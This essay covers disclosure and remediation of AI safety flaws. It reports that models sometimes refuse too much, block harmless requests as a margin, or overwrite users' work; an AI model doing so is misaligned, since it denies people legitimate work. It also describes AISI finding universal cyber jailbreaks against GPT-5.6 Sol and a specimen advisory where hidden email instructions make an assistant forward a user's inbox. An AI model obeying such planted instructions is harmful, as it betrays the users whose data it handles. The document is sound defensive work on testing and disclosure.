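A company that hosts a model can change it for everyone at once, often without notice, but it doesn't always update every product on the same day. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two versions by month of release. An advisory that reported a result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" without the month would have been ambiguous from that day on.

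If a model's weights are available to download, the developer can't recall old copies, and some people will have trained theirs further. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, argues that organisations which accept vulnerability reports now have to plan for these uncontrolled variants. A filter on the developer's servers doesn't protect downloaded copies.

The advisory for an open model must therefore mainly address the people who run the model. They can add their own filter, restrict what the model may do, or move to the new weights. The developer can report how well each measure worked in its own tests, but not whether its users are safe.

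### What each remedy leaves open

Filters are attractive because the company can add one without changing the model. The model remains just as likely to give the harmful answer, so an attacker only has to find a request that the filter doesn't detect. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of cyber cases. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so these figures don't show what share of ordinary misuse gets through.

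A stricter filter catches more attacks and also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. OpenAI reduces the disruption by letting people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

Retraining changes the model itself, so other companies' products also benefit once they adopt the new version. But it can't easily change one behaviour without affecting others. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training examples in areas where earlier models had refused too little or too much. Without filters, GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe answers to 94.3% of the most severe biology requests, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5's 95.8%. It answered 98.9% of harmless ones, up from 91.7%. A company that reported only the second result would hide the slight drop in safe answers.

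Changing the system prompt is faster. OpenAI puts its rules on when a model must ask for confirmation in the system prompt, partly so that it can update them quickly. But a model doesn't always follow its instructions. In OpenAI's tests of computer use, Sol scored 0.99 on asking for confirmation before high-stakes messages, 0.98 on financial transactions and 0.93 on a general set. A new model may also behave differently without an old instruction. OpenAI used to add cautious prompts to stop its models overwriting users' work, but replaced them with training in GPT-5.6. Sol scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5.

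Reducing permissions can end a harm. If the email assistant can't send mail, no prompt can make it forward the inbox. But it may still write a false summary, and customers lose a feature they paid for. Requiring the user's approval keeps the feature, but some users will approve messages without reading them. Neither option helps with a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write weapon instructions, because the text itself is the harm.

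Account monitoring targets the attacker rather than the model. After repeated suspicious requests, OpenAI may watch an account more closely, restrict it or ban it. Companies that build on its models can attach an identifier to each of their own users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company. OpenAI admits that this approach is imprecise. It may come too late to stop the first harmful answer, and a banned attacker can open another account. It is even less effective against prompt injection, because the suspicious requests come from the victim's account.

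Withdrawing a hosted model is the most certain remedy, but also the most disruptive. The suspension of Fable 5, for example, also cut off people who used it for harmless work. OpenAI partially withdraws access by limiting the most sensitive cyber and biology abilities to users it has vetted. Withdrawing an open-weight model only stops new downloads from the developer's own page.

Cattell and colleagues also list redefining the model's purpose as an option. The DEF CON panel did something similar when it added a warning about professional advice to OLMo's model card. The model could still make up laws, but its users had less reason to rely on them.

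### Testing a claimed fix

Suppose the mail company adds its filter on 14 September and wants to know how well the filter works. The company should first test it on the researcher's original message, with the same configuration and the same definition of failure. This is the easiest test to pass, because the filter may have learned to recognise only her wording.

Next the company needs variants that the filter's builders have never seen. Somebody else writes 200 new messages that fit the definition of the class, and the company tries each one with the filter off, then with it on. Without the first run, it couldn't tell whether the filter had stopped a message or the message had never worked. Once the engineers use these variants to improve the filter, they need new ones for the next test.

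The last set consists of harmless requests, to measure how often the filter gets in the way. It should include near misses, such as a real email in which a colleague asks the user to forward a document. Invented results might look like this:

| Test | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Original message, 200 attempts | 12 failures (6%) | 0 failures |
| 200 unseen variants, one attempt each | 18 failures (9%) | 4 failures (2%) |
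| 1,000 harmless requests | 3 wrongly blocked (0.3%) | 27 wrongly blocked (2.7%) |

If the company had tested only the original message, it might have announced that the problem was fixed. But an attacker who emailed new variants to 1,000 users could still expect to steal about 20 inboxes, down from 90 before the partial fix. The fix also blocks more harmless emails. Someone who has 100 of them summarised each week now has about three wrongly blocked a week, up from about one every three weeks.

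The zero in the first row also needs care. To find the highest failure rate that it allows, the company can ask at what rate 200 clean attempts would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$$

This is a one-sided limit at 95% confidence. The Wilson interval given earlier reaches 1.9% because it leaves room for error on both sides. At a true rate of 1.5%, the chance of at least one failure in another 200 attempts is

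$$1 - (1-0.015)^{200} \approx 95\%$$

So the company could see no successful attacks in 200 attempts, and an attacker who made another 200 the next day could still be very likely to succeed. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate to 0.1% would take 2,995 attempts with no successes, and the result would still apply only to that one message.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem before GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026. In repeated rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed its safeguards, and AISI tried again. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round so far, often within hours. Some worked on long agent tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

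By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. AISI still expected more testing to turn up new jailbreaks from the same classes.

The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw immediately how the filters had labelled each message. Real attackers don't have these advantages, so they would probably need longer than a few hours.

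OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. At first the attack got past the safeguards and solved the task 10.0% of the time, but this dropped to 0% after OpenAI improved the safeguards. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of attempts, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. This means the 0% came from the safeguards and not from the attack making the model less capable.

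A reader still needs the number of attempts to interpret that 0%, and the result covers only a single attack.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Sol in its later test, but it used only fixed attacks, whereas AISI's experts could adapt theirs as they learned how the safeguards responded. An advisory that reported only FAR.AI's result would make Sol look much safer than one that reported only AISI's, so it matters who did the testing and how.

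AISI had a different problem with the previous model, GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI couldn't check how well the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI had deployed was misconfigured. An advisory for that jailbreak should have stated that OpenAI had changed its safeguards and that no outsider had confirmed whether the changes worked.

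Incomplete repairs can still be useful. Computer Weekly reported that AISI could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from minutes. A registry could record this time next to the success rate.

### Replacing "fixed" with a dated status

Software suppliers can use a format called VEX to state whether a vulnerability affects a product. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) allows four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. A supplier that chooses "affected" must also tell users what to do, a good rule for AI too. But the email assistant would be "affected" both before and after the filter, even though the rate for new variants fell from 9% to 2%. "Fixed" would be worse, because customers would stop taking precautions.

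A registry for AI failures could keep "under investigation" and "not affected" and use these statuses for the rest:

| Status | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Affected | The failure occurs, and no remedy has measurably lowered its rate |
| Reduced | Tests show a lower rate than before, but the failure still occurs |
| Not observed in n attempts | The latest test found no failures, and the record gives n |
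| Returned | The rate has clearly risen since an earlier, better result |
| Retired | Nobody can use the affected configuration any more |

Each status needs a date, the configuration and the name of whoever ran the test. If the results differ, as they do here between the original message and the variants, the flaw should get the worse status, "reduced". An open model can rarely be "retired", because somebody will have kept a copy.

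A registry needs a threshold for changing a flaw's status to "returned". Suppose the status is "not observed in 200 attempts" and a new test finds one failure in 200. The failure rate may have been 0.5% all along, so the registry should change the status to "reduced", not "returned". Seven failures in 200 would justify "returned", because the whole Wilson interval would lie above 1.5%, the upper bound from the first test.

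The supplier should retest whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the filter or the assistant's tools. It should also retest when somebody reports a new attack of the same class or a technique it had kept secret becomes public. Woolslayer, in *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, notes that newer standards emphasise continuous validation because all these parts keep changing after launch. His employer, HackerOne, runs bug bounties, so it benefits from such rules, but the GPT-5.6 update in August supports his point.

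Customers and outside researchers can't see most of these changes, so they need to test on a schedule. Automatically sending the original message fifty times a day would have about a 95% chance of catching a return to the old 6% failure rate on the first day. If the failure came back at only 1%, the chance would be 39% on the first day and 97% within a week.

CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) describes issuing a status as a business decision for most suppliers. A supplier with a good result has little reason to test again, so the registry should show the age of every status and mark it as out of date once the retest date passes.

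### How much to publish

Attackers look for information about unfixed flaws. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. But customers who don't know about a flaw can't protect themselves from it.

The type of attack and its effect are the safest details to release and often the most useful. A customer who learns that hidden text in emails can make the assistant send mail can turn on approval for outgoing messages. An attacker learns little, because the technique is already well known. The supplier should publish both details when the embargo ends, even if it has no fix yet.

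An attack's success rate should normally be published with the advisory, along with the number of attempts and the configuration tested. From a published rate of 2%, an attacker can work out that about 150 tries give a 95% chance of success. But the attacker could also learn this by trying, and most customers don't have the time or skill to measure the rate themselves. Delay is easier to justify when a table of rates would lead attackers to the one company that hasn't yet responded to a dangerous jailbreak.

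The supplier can usually wait until a remedy is in place before publishing redacted evidence, such as a log with the attack and the harmful output removed. This evidence helps outsiders judge whether the supplier counted failures sensibly. A second person should check the redaction, because an expert may be able to rebuild the prompt from a few remaining words.

The full prompt is the hardest detail to justify publishing. A prompt that gets a model to help with weapons should stay with the affected developers, a coordinator and vetted testers, even after a fix. Publishing a prompt that only makes a chatbot swear does little harm once there is a fix, and it lets other people repeat the test. If a prompt is already circulating widely, the advisory should mention this, because customers face a more urgent risk.

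Keeping a jailbreak prompt secret protects people less when a model's weights are open than when the model is hosted, because anyone with the weights can train away its refusals.

In September 2025, the UK's AISI and National Cyber Security Centre addressed the same trade-off in *From bugs to bypasses*, their guidance on handling reports of people getting past AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the guidance recommends a clear scope, an internal review before a programme opens, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing. It warns that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* adds that developers need mature security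 management first, or they may mishandle the reports.

The guidance leaves open how developers should mitigate the weaknesses and how public a programme should be, but its advice on identifiers suggests a way to keep prompts private while still allowing claims to be checked. The supplier can deposit the full evidence with the registry under the flaw's number and publish the file's hash. Vetted testers can then request the evidence by number and use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it.

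### A specimen advisory

The advisory below is for the email assistant. Both the assistant and the company that sells it, Example Mail, are invented. The company has left approval for outgoing mail turned off by default because many customers use the assistant to send routine replies.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Hostile emails can make Example Mail's assistant forward private messages |
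| Identifiers | Flaw F-207. Instance of class C-12, instructions hidden in text that a model reads. The underlying model has its own record, F-198. |
| Published | 22 September 2026, version 1 |
| Status | Reduced, 18 September 2026. Example Mail ran the tests, and no outsider has repeated them. |
| Effect | A stranger can email a user and, if the user asks for a summary, cause the assistant to send messages from the inbox to an outside address. |
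| Known incidents | None found in sending logs from 1 June to 14 September. Example Mail has no earlier logs. |
| Affected configuration | Web application, paid accounts, June version of the underlying model, with permission to send mail without approval. Users can't see the model version. Example Mail hasn't tested the mobile app. |
| Rate before the remedy | Original message: 12 failures in 200 attempts (95% interval 3.5% to 10.2%). Unseen variants: 18 in 200 (5.8% to 13.8%). |
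| Rate after the remedy | Original message: 0 in 200, which still allows a rate of up to 1.5%. Unseen variants: 4 in 200 (0.8% to 5.0%). |
| Severity | CVSS 3.1 score of 6.5 (medium), assessed by Example Mail on 18 September 2026. |
| Remedy | Since 14 September a filter has checked incoming emails before the assistant reads them. It covers all web accounts, and users have nothing to install. |
| What remains | The model still follows some hidden instructions, and some newly worded emails get past the filter. |
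| Side effects | The filter wrongly blocked 27 of 1,000 harmless requests, compared with 3 before. Users can still open and read a blocked email themselves. |
| User action | Turn on "Ask before sending" and read each message before approving it. Until then, don't ask for summaries of emails from strangers. Check the Sent folder for messages you didn't write, and report any to Example Mail's security address. |
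| Withheld evidence | The original message, the variants and the full logs. Vetted testers can request them from the registry under F-207. The machine-readable copy of this advisory contains the file's hash. |
| Next test | After any change to the model, system prompt, filter or tools, and no later than 18 December 2026. |
| History | 6 August: a researcher reported the flaw. 12 August: Example Mail reproduced it. 14 September: Example Mail added the filter. 18 September: Example Mail changed the status from "affected" to "reduced". |
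| Credit | An independent researcher, who asked Example Mail not to name her. |
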